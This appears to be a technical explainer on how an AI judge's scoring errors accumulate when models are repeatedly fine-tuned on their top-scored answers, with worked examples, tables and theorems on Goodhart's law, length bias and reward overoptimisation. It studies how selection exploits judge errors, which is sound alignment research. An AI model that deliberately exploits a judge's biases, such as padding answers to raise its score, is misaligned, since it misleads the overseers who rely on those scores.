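# How errors in AI judges build up when models are selected by their scores over many rounds

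## Selecting a model by a judge's scores, round after round

A language model can write many answers of varying quality to the same request. Developers improve the model by collecting several answers, scoring each one and training the model further on the highest-scoring ones. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so another model, called a judge, often does it. Some judges are reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give a text a single numerical score. Others are ordinary chat models instructed to mark an answer against a list of criteria.

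The newly trained model can go through the same process again, as can each model after it. Each pass is a round, and the model before the first round is the base model. No judge's scores exactly match what people want, so every round favours some answers because they are good and others because of the judge's mistakes. Over many rounds, those mistakes may stay small or come to dominate, depending largely on what kind they are.

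### One round, step by step

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the model writes four answers, which the judge scores out of ten. The first gives the right method but leaves out the rinsing, and scores 5. The second gives the full method in four lines and scores 7. The third surrounds the same method with a page of background on hard water and scores 9. The fourth recommends buying a new kettle and scores 3. The developer keeps only the third answer.

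The developer repeats this for thousands of other requests, keeping one answer for each. A training program then fine-tunes the model, adjusting its parameters so that the kept answers, and answers like them, become more probable. If the judge often picked long answers, the new model will tend to write longer ones. In round two, the new model writes four new answers to each request.

Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the top score is called best-of-n, so this is best-of-4. *RAFT* (2023) describes almost the same loop. The method samples several answers per prompt, fine-tunes the model on the best, and repeats until the reward stops rising. It uses only the ranking of the answers, which makes it less sensitive to the scale of the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the same stages under the name rejection sampling, and adds that practical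 choices, including which prompts and reward model to use, are poorly documented in the literature.

### Where developers use such loops

An early large-scale case is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta trained successive versions of its chat model, using best-of-K selection alone up to the fourth. It then added reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly in training instead of using them to pick examples. Meta ran the selection only on its largest model and trained the smaller ones on the examples selected from it. It scored each batch with the best reward model it had at the time, so the judge could change between rounds.

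The judges in that work learned from human preferences. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced part of that human feedback with feedback from an AI that followed a short list of written principles, which made it possible to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful outputs. Anthropic still uses a similar approach. According to its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models, Claude writes responses and ranks possible responses, and all of this can be used to train future versions of Claude. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) went further and had the model in training score its own answers.

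Judges also filter synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. For *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model with 3.8 billion parameters scored synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the developers kept every pair that scored 4 or more. Each pair only had to reach that score, whereas best-of-n compares answers with each other. Other developers use judges to build pairs of a better and a worse answer, as in *Olmo 3* (2025), or train a judge specifically for the job, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

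Such a loop can also arise without anyone planning it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures. A later model trained on such a dataset learns from best-of-4 picks, with the users as judges.

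### Score, true value and error

It helps to split a judge's score into two parts. Following the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, let V be the true value of an output, meaning how good it is by the standard people intend. Let X be the judge's error. The score U is then

U = V + X.

This is true of any judge, because X is U minus V. The assumptions come later, in the claims about how X behaves. Here are the kettle answers again, with invented true values.

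| Answer | True value V | Error X | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rinsing | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Full method, four lines | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Full method, one page | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| Buy a new kettle | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The errors average zero across the four answers, so this judge is neither harsh nor lenient overall, but the answer it picked has an error of +2. Choosing the answer with the highest U favors high X as well as high V, even when nobody wants X.

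This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The more familiar modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, two of which matter most for judges.

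*Regressional* error is random error in the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score equals the true value plus normally distributed noise. An output with a very high score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has positive noise, so on average it is worse than its score suggests. They regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Random noise is a common form of judge error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers fifty times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth did. The cases were hard because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some of the inconsistency may come from a bias toward the answer shown first, which one of the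 judges clearly had. Still, best-of-n often has to choose between answers about this close in quality, and luck then decides many of the choices.

Combining repeated judgments reduces this noise. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer for that reason, and Yagubyan found that a majority of eleven votes was enough, on average, to recover the fifty-vote verdict 95% of the time. But repetition cannremove a mistake that the judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found judges that were consistent with themselves but wrong, each in its own direction, so more repetitions only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong mark.

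*Extremal* error appears when selection pushes outputs outside the range where score and value were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The judge may have learned a simplified rule that fits ordinary outputs well but extreme ones badly, or the relation between score and value may change past some point. They compare the second case to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for it.

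Answer length is the standard example for judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a hypothetical reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It would score longer answers higher even at lengths where more words no longer help. They report that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

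*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 for a preference for longer answers. When one answer was complete and the other was cut off partway, all five correctly chose the complete, longer one at least 88% of the time. Soumik then padded answers to about 2.8 times their length, in pairs that a fair judge should call a tie. Three of the judges favoured the padded version. The most affected, Llama 3.3, chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points. GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version, so the bias is common but not universal. Where a judge has this bias, a single round of selection may do little harm, because 300 words often do answer a question better than 50, but it becomes a problem if later rounds keep favouring longer answers.

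*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (guessing beyond it). Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the judge can look accurate on every ordinary output that anyone checks.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two classes are causal error, where changing something that only correlates with quality raises the score without improving quality, and adversarial error, where another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

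### Tails and distance

How bad a judge's errors can get depends partly on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is light-tailed if the probability of an error above a given size falls at least exponentially fast as the size grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than that. The bell curve is light-tailed, so an error above six standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one above three. If the probability instead falls with the cube of the size, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and doubling the size makes an error only eight times rarer. With enough samples, a judge with heavy-tailed errors will eventually give some poor answer an enormous score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error follows a bell curve, and a strong one when the error has a power-law tail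 thicker than that of the goal.

The other idea is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's. For each output from the new model, we calculate how many times more likely the new model was to write it than the old model was. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over the new model's outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. Keeping the best of n answers moves the distribution by log n − (n−1)/n nats if no scores tie. For best-of-4 that is 0.64 nats, so the kept answers are, on a geometric average, about 1.9 times as likely as they were before. The most extreme selection that Gao and colleagues tried, best-of-60,000, comes to about 10 nats.

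Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the judge's score during reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues explain that this is meant to keep the model's output close to the kind the judge scores reliably. But KL divergence is only a rough guide to danger because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a tiny, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

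### Three things that "bounded" can mean

People discussing judge error often confuse three quantities, all of which appear in the kettle example. The kept answer scored 9 but was worth 7, so the judge overstated its value by 2. The average of this difference over a model's outputs is the *judge-truth gap*. The four answers were worth 6 on average, so the kept answer was worth 1 more than a typical answer from the unselected model. Over many rounds, the equivalent is the model's *true value compared with the base model*. The judge also passed over the four-line answer, which was worth 8. That loss of 1 is the *shortfall from the best attainable*. The best attainable is the true value that selection by an error-free judge would have reached with the same number of answers and rounds.

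Gao and colleagues use "shortfall" for the difference between predicted and actual reward in their experiments. That difference is the judge-truth gap, and "shortfall" has a different meaning here.

The gap between the judge's scores and the answers' true value can grow while the model keeps improving. In one example, a base model's answers are worth 5 points on average, and the judge gives higher scores to a confident tone, which is unrelated to quality here. True values and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.03 points, and scores have no upper limit. In each round, the developer keeps the answer the judge scores highest out of four. The example also assumes that the next model matches the kept answers on average, including their tone, and varies as much as the previous model.

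| Round | Average score | Average true value | Judge-truth gap | True value with an error-free judge | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 5.75 | 0.75 | 6.06 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 6.50 | 1.50 | 7.12 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 8.18 | 0.93 |

Half of every gain in score is error, so the gap between score and true value widens by 0.75 each round, while true value also rises by 0.75. Someone who tracked only the gap would see the error growing and miss the steady improvement over the base model. The constant spread is the least realistic assumption here. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model retrains only on its own selected outputs, and the reward has an upper limit, the variation in reward shrinks towards zero, so a real loop would slow down.

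A judge that adds two points to every answer has a gap of 2 from the start, but its shortfall is zero because it picks exactly what an error-free judge would pick. Overoptimisation occurs when selection goes so far that the score still rises while true value falls. An overoptimised model may still be better than the base model for some time. Kwa and colleagues reserve the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a worse outcome, in which the score grows without limit and true value ends up no higher than the base model's.

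The claim that a judge's errors "stay bounded" can mean three things, each involving a fixed limit that holds for any number of rounds. If the gap is bounded, the scores never overstate true value by more than that limit. If the loss against the base model is bounded, true value never falls further than that below where it started. If the shortfall is bounded, the model never trails what an error-free judge would have produced by more than that. If the pattern in the table continued forever, there would be no loss against the base model, but the gap and the shortfall would both grow without limit.

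## How repeated rounds of selection add up

The three-round table above assumed that each new model varies as much as the one before. Suppose instead that each new model writes each answer as often as that answer appears among the kept ones. If the judge also stays the same, the outcome of any number of rounds can be calculated directly from the base model.

The calculation treats each request separately. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives the answer x, and pₜ(x) the probability after t rounds. The judge's score for x is U(x), as before. Selection depends only on this score, regardless of how much of it reflects the answer's value and how much is the judge's error.

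### Choosing in proportion to e^score

Ferbach and colleagues designed their selection rule with people choosing pictures in mind, so it includes some chance. The model draws K outputs, and the judge picks one with probability proportional to e^U, where U is the output's score and e is about 2.718. An output that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to win. For the four kettle answers, which scored 5, 7, 9 and 3, the rule picks the one-page answer 86% of the time and the four-line answer 12% of the time. If every score were ten times larger, the top answer would win practically every draw, as in best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule with a temperature that can be adjusted to give anything from best-of-n to no selection at all.

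How much more common does a particular answer x become in one round? It can turn up in any of the K places in the draw, and it then has to win against K − 1 rivals. Its new probability is

p₁(x) = p₀(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins. Written out, H(x) is the average of

K · e^U(x) / (e^U(x) + the sum of e^U over the K − 1 rivals),

with the rivals drawn at random from the current model. A chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so H lies between 0 and K. With four candidates, one round can make an answer at most four times as common, however high its score. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a small K therefore restrains the loop.

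The average of H over the model's outputs is exactly 1, so some answers can gain only if others lose. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the same update in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* and prove that H always ranks answers in the order of their scores.

Fine-tuning makes the kept answers as probable as possible on average. The distribution that does this best is the one they came from, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training copies that distribution, p₀·H, exactly.

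H is awkward to apply repeatedly because the rivals improve from round to round. A very large K removes the difficulty. By the law of large numbers, the sum over the rivals divided by K settles at the average of e^U over the current model's outputs, and H(x) becomes e^U(x) divided by that average. The divisor is the same for every answer. Each round therefore multiplies every answer's probability by e^U(x) and rescales the total to one. After t rounds,

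pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·U(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". A one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7 in one round and by about 22,000 in ten.

The step to large K requires the average of e^U to be finite in every round. By round t, this means the average of e^(t·U) over the base model's outputs must be finite. Scores that have an upper limit or follow a bell curve always meet this condition, but scores with a heavy upper tail fail it from the first round.

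How large K has to be depends on how widely the scores vary. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the KL divergence between the large-K result and the result for a given K is at most ln(1 + c²/K), where c is the standard deviation of e^U divided by its mean. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one point, this bound is 0.36 nats at K = 4 and 0.02 at K = 100. With a standard deviation of two points, it is 2.7 nats at K = 4 and 0.43 at K = 100. Scores from a judge that marks out of ten could easily have a standard deviation of two points, so the large-K formula may be a poor guide to a loop that draws four answers.

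### Each round loosens a penalty

The large-K result has the same form as the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. There, the developer looks for the model q that maximises

average score − β · KL(q, p₀).

The second term is the KL penalty from the previous section. Its weight β is the number of points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base model. The solution, q*, is p₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β), rescaled to sum to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. For any model q, the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and q* are the same, so only q* maximizes the objective.

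Setting β = 1/t gives exactly the model that t rounds of selection produce. Ferbach and colleagues call this surprising, because their loop contains no explicit penalty and the training program never receives a score. One round is equivalent to a penalty of one point per nat. Ten rounds reduce the equivalent penalty to a tenth of a point per nat, so the model moves much further before the penalty outweighs the gain in score.

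A developer who does use an explicit penalty can loosen it in the same way, perhaps without meaning to. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares penalising distance from the base model in every round with resetting the reference to the latest model. Training keeps searching for improvements near the starting point if the reference is fixed, whereas resetting it keeps each step small but lets the steps accumulate. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, analyse this kind of repetition for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and identify it with mirror descent, an optimisation method.

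If copying is exact, T rounds with penalty weight β, each penalty measured from the latest model, produce the same model as a single round with weight β/T measured from the base model. A penalty measured from the latest model therefore limits how much the model changes in each round, but not how far it can move from the base model over many rounds.

### Best-of-n over several rounds

Most loops with an AI judge keep only the top answer. The arithmetic is easier for these loops, and it doesn't require a large K or a condition on averages.

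Suppose no two answers have the same score. In the first round of best-of-4, each kept answer has beaten three others. In round two, the new model writes four answers, each equivalent to a round-one winner, and the judge keeps the best. Each round-one winner was the best of four, so this answer is equivalent to the best of 16 answers from the base model. A third round makes it the best of 64. In general, T rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^T from the base model.

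If a fraction F of the base model's answers score no higher than some level, then the best of n answers scores no higher than that level with probability Fⁿ. A second round raises this to the power n again, giving F^(n²). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used this identity in *BOND* to design a training method. They trained a model to imitate the best of a small number of its own samples, then repeated the process starting from the improved model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that stopping after one round leaves the model only as good as best-of-n from the original.

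The KL formula for best-of-n from the previous section applies with n^T in place of n, which gives

T · ln n − 1 + n^(−T) nats.

The table shows the results for n = 4. The last column shows how many standard deviations the new average is above the old one, assuming the base model's scores follow a bell curve.

| Rounds | Equivalent candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Average score (standard deviations above base) |
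|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 4.87 |

After the first round, each round adds nearly the same distance, approaching ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The gain in score per round shrinks because the kept answers resemble one another more than the original ones did. One round of best-of-4 cuts the standard deviation of the scores to 70% of its original value.

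In the three-round example from the previous section, exact copying would bring the average score to 8.41 instead of 9.50. After ten rounds, the average would be about 12.1 with exact copying and 20 with constant variation.

Repetition also makes extreme selection possible with far fewer answers. The best-of-60,000 test by Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 answers to each request. Eight rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-65,536, but they need only 32 answers per request, plus eight rounds of training. A developer who would never think of picking the best of 65,536 answers could select just as strongly by running an ordinary loop eight times.

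Best-of-n also has an equivalent KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues show that if each answer's score is replaced by the logarithm of the fraction of base-model answers that score no higher, best-of-n solves the penalised problem with weight 1/(n − 1). For best-of-4, that weight is 1/3 after one round, 1/63 after three and about one in a million after ten. These weights are not directly comparable with the 1/t above, because they apply to ranks instead of points.

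### How fast the model moves from the base

The large-K rule behaves differently when the scores follow a bell curve. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(t·U) shifts the curve towards higher scores without changing its width. If the standard deviation is σ, each round adds σ² to the average score, and the KL divergence after t rounds is t²σ²/2. The square root of the divergence therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With σ equal to one point, the divergence is 0.5 nats after one round, 4.5 after three and 50 after ten.

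Gao and colleagues observed a similar pattern in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and the judge's score eventually grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. Each step was a small update rather than a full round of selection, so their result supports the general pattern more than the exact formula.

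This growth cannot continue indefinitely when K is finite. No answer can become more than K times as common in one round, or more than K^T times as common in T rounds, so the KL divergence is at most T·ln K. For K = 4, that limit is 2.8 nats after two rounds and 4.2 after three. The large-K formula with σ = 1 gives 4.5 nats after three rounds, which is over the limit. With 100 candidates per round, the formula first exceeds the limit in round ten. Repeated best-of-n comes within one nat of the limit for any number of rounds.

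Those figures for best-of-n depend on the model rarely writing the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the usual KL formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

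They find the formula accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to choosing from about a million candidates (n = 4¹⁰), so every answer would need a base probability far below one in a trillion. Long answers can easily be that improbable, but when the only possible answers are yes and no, one of them must have a probability of at least one half.

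KL divergence also depends on its direction. The figures so far average over the new model's answers. The other direction averages over the base model's answers and measures how much less likely the new model is to write them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n on this second divergence for best-of-n. When no answers repeat, three rounds of best-of-4 reach the bound, which is 59 nats, compared with 3.2 in the usual direction. Five rounds reach 1,016 nats. A model can therefore seem fairly close to the base model by the usual measure even when it has almost stopped writing most of the answers the base model gave.

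### Where repeated selection ends

If scores have an upper limit, the process runs out of room. Ferbach and colleagues show how in their Lemma 2.2, which concerns the average of e^U. If M is the highest score that the base model's outputs can reach, each round raises that average by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of e^U) / e^M.

The proof compares the candidates in pairs. When two candidates have the same score, the judge's choice between them doesn't matter. When their scores differ, the expected gain depends on the squared difference between their values of e^U, and averaging those squares over all pairs gives the variance. The average score also rises, because H is larger for answers with higher scores.

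The gain therefore depends on variety that selection uses up. The average of e^U cannot exceed e^M, so the total gain over all rounds is finite, which is why the variance shrinks towards zero.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the base model's answers score 1, the rest score 0, and selection follows the large-K rule. Over five rounds, the share of answers scoring 1 rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. The largest gain comes in the third round, when the two scores are almost equally common. After ten rounds the share is 99.96%, so further selection can barely raise it. The large-K rule could keep raising bell-curve scores by the same amount each round because a bell curve has no maximum.

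Theorem 2.1 in the same work shows that if the base model gives positive probability to outputs with the top score, the loop converges to a model that produces only those outputs. Their relative proportions stay the same as in the base model, because H treats outputs with the same score alike. If 1% of the base model's outputs have the top score, the final model produces only that 1%, and its KL divergence from the base model is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. How good those outputs really are depends on the judge's errors at the top of its scale.

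Selection reaches its end point sooner when each round has more candidates (K). For scores between −1 and 1, Wei and colleagues derive a minimum rate at which a lower-scoring output loses ground. In the simplest setting, if one output scores half a point below another, its odds relative to the higher-scoring one fall by at least 11% per round when K is 4 and by at least 37% when K is 100. As K grows without limit, the drop per round approaches 39%.

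Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the convergence theorem to pickers with varying tastes. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the scores can lead to a final model that has no outputs in common with the one the correct scores would produce. This can happen when the base model has outputs that score just below the top, because the error only has to lift some of those above the rest.

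How soon this matters depends on the selection rule. Suppose two equally common answers deserve 9.00 and 8.99, but the judge wrongly gives the second 9.01. Under the large-K rule, the worse answer's odds grow by 1% per round. It is about 10% more common than the better answer after ten rounds, and 150 times as common after about 500. Under best-of-4, the size of the lead doesn't matter. The better answer is selected only if all four draws produce it, so its share falls to 1 in 16 after the first round and 1 in 65,536 after the second.

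A tiny error that the judge makes every time can therefore decide the outcome of best-of-n almost at once. When two answers are nearly equal in value, as here, choosing the worse one matters little. The harm comes from whatever else the favoured answers have in common.

The narrowing comes from selecting by a single fixed score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting by several reward functions can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mixture instead.

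### How real training differs

No training run copies its data exactly, so these results serve better as a benchmark for a loop than as a forecast.

One difference is that exact copying only changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already write, while fine-tuning on some answers also makes similar ones more likely. Suppose the base model would write an 800-word answer to the kettle question once in a billion attempts. With exact copying, ten rounds of best-of-4 can make it at most 1,048,576 times as likely, or about one in 950, even if the judge gives it the highest score of all. With fine-tuning, training on 300-word answers that beat 200-word ones may make 400-word answers more likely, including ones that nobody has sampled or scored. A real loop can therefore reach unfamiliar outputs, where the judge may be unreliable, sooner than the theory implies.

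Shu and colleagues list the ways that training on a finite set of scored answers can also miss its theoretical target. The sample may contain none of the best answers, and further passes over the same data cannot supply them. A few answers may carry most of the weight, so the result depends heavily on luck. The remaining errors come from generalisation, incomplete optimisation and the limits of the model itself.

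Sessa and colleagues measured imperfect copying directly in a summarisation task. They trained a model towards its own best-of-8 distribution with three objectives and tracked how close it came. One objective, plain fine-tuning on the selected answers, is the method used in the loop described here. It raised the judge's scores more slowly than the other two, which also trained the model on feedback about its own current answers. Plain fine-tuning tends to spread probability too widely, so a loop that relies on it may produce less selection than the n^T calculation predicts.

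The loss of variety that the theorem predicts appears in trained networks. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator ten times on its own selected pictures, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, with an image classifier as the judge. When the score was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes.

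In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. The score didn't depend on which class that was, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. As the average score rose, the proportions of the ten classes grew steadily more uneven. The classifier's uneven confidence had a visible effect within ten rounds, even though the copying was imperfect.

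The result of training also depends on the path taken, which the formulas do not capture. In theory, resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the latest model in every round has the same optimum as keeping the base model as the reference and reducing the penalty's weight to β/i in round i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that they performed differently in practice. It reports that resets lead training towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the model barely affect its score, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Two training loops with the same judge and the same theoretical optimum can therefore pick up different amounts of the judge's error.

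## Random error in an unchanged judge

Regressional error is easiest to follow over many rounds when it is independent of an answer's true value. The error then varies randomly between answers but stays the same for any given answer. If an unchanged judge scores an answer two points too high in round one, it does so again in round five. Selecting models by their scores therefore carries forward a tendency to give overrated answers as well as good ones. Errors that are redrawn in each round add up differently.

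### How much of a gain is real

Suppose that true value V and error X are independent and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues prove that outputs with a score of u then have an average true value of

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + s · (u − E[U]), where s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

E means the average over the base model's outputs, and Var is the variance. The fraction s is the share of a score gain that is real. If value and error have equal variance, s is one half, and an output that scores four points above average is worth two points more than average. The formula also holds approximately when values follow a bell curve and errors stay within a small fixed distance of their mean.

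A developer can estimate s, the real share, from how often the judge picks the better of two outputs. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), this accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π when score and value follow bell curves, where ρ is the correlation between them. If the judge's error is independent of value, s equals ρ². A judge that is right on 75% of pairs therefore has an s of 50%. At 61.5% accuracy s is 12%, and at 79.4% it is 64%.

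Animal breeders have long used the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested it on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions. The error came from chance variation in scores on this small test instead of from an AI judge, so Hu and Tang could measure true gains on other questions.

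Across nine setups and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the share of the winner's advantage that was real differed from the formula's prediction by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this share where a few rewrites were disastrous and the gains did not follow a bell curve. With 16 questions, the share ranged from 1% to 51%. Hu and Tang could also estimate it from a loop's own records. Discounting the winners' advantages by that estimate reduced the error in their average from 5.0 points to 0.6 points.

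### Adding up the rounds

The formula describes the base model's outputs, but it still holds after any number of rounds if each round copies the selected outputs exactly. Selection depends only on the score, so it changes how common each score is but not the mix of good and lucky outputs at that score. The same share of the rise in average score is therefore real improvement, however far the average rises.

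Under the e^score rule with many candidates, t rounds multiply an output's probability by e^(t·U), which is e^(t·V) times e^(t·X). Because V and X are independent, the first factor affects only the distribution of values and the second only the distribution of errors. Both bell curves move up without changing width:

- true value rises by t·Var(V);
- error rises by t·Var(X).

The judge-truth gap therefore grows without limit, while true value keeps rising and never drops below the base model's.

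Var(X) does not appear in the formula for true value, so an error-free judge would have produced exactly the same improvement. Noise spreads the scores out, and the e^score rule selects more strongly when scores are further apart, which offsets the noise. The stronger selection also moves the model further from the base model. With both variances equal to one, the KL divergence after t rounds is t² nats, compared with t²/2 for an error-free judge. Since t rounds with K candidates can produce at most t·ln K nats, a loop with 100 candidates must fall behind the formula by round five, compared with round ten for an error-free judge.

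Best-of-n ignores the size of a lead, so noise does cost it true value. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, gives the exact gain from one selection among n candidates:

gain in true value = eₙ · Var(V) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)).

Here eₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve (mean zero, standard deviation one). *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) shows how to calculate it. T rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^T, so the same formula covers a whole loop. The table uses best-of-4, where V and X both follow standard bell curves.

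| Rounds | Average score | Average true value | True value with an error-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 4.87 |

Half of each score is error, so the gap between the score and the true value always equals the true value. The loop achieves about 71% of what it would with an error-free judge, which is the square root of one half, the share of the score that is real. That percentage stays constant, but the shortfall grows from about 0.3 after one round to about 1.4 after ten.

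More selection can make up for a noisier judge, but it leaves a much larger gap between score and true value. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* calculates that a judge with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match what one with 79.4% accuracy gets from 8, which is almost five rounds of best-of-4 instead of one and a half. Selecting with either judge raises true value by about 1.1 standard deviations. If the scores are true value plus independent noise, the better judge overstates the result by about 0.65 standard deviations and the worse one by about 8.

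*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit on the gap that holds even if error and value are not independent. The winner's error is at most the largest error among the candidates. If errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors averages at most σ√(2 ln n). Over T rounds of best-of-n with exact copying, the limit becomes σ√(2T ln n), so the gap can grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. For ten rounds of best-of-4 with σ = 1, the limit is 5.3, compared with a gap of 3.45 in the table.

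Hu and Tang reused one test set in every round of their loops, so instructions that scored too high by chance kept that advantage. The gap was larger with smaller test sets, whose scores are noisier. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score overstated accuracy by 13.6 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1.7 with 256, not counting the error already present in the starting instructions' score.

### Why true value can grow without limit

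These results do not depend on bell curves alone. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about independent, light-tailed error, for two ways of selecting.

Their Theorem 4 covers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. It assumes that:

- V and X are both light-tailed;
- V has no upper limit;
- U has a continuous distribution, so that no single score has a positive probability;
- V and X are independent, which the statement of the theorem omits but the discussion adds.

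As β approaches zero, the optimal model's average true value then grows without limit. Setting β = 1/t gives the corresponding result for t rounds of the e^score rule.

This is because the optimal model multiplies an output's probability by the two factors separated above, e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Since the error is independent of true value, the second factor has the same average among outputs at every true value, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. True values are then reweighted only by e^(V/β), as they would be if the judge made no errors. Lowering β favours high values more strongly, and if V has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as β falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar separation, in which error distorts the selection of true value only through how it varies with true value.

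This argument requires the average of e^(U/β) to be finite for every β, so the tails must fall faster than any exponential. This condition is stricter than being light-tailed.

Theorem 6 covers a simpler kind of selection, which keeps every output that scores above a threshold. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the kept outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

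For any true value c, an output worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for an output worth more than c + 1. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4, and an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one above 9. As the threshold rises, the share of selected outputs worth less than c therefore approaches zero. This is true for every c, so the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit.

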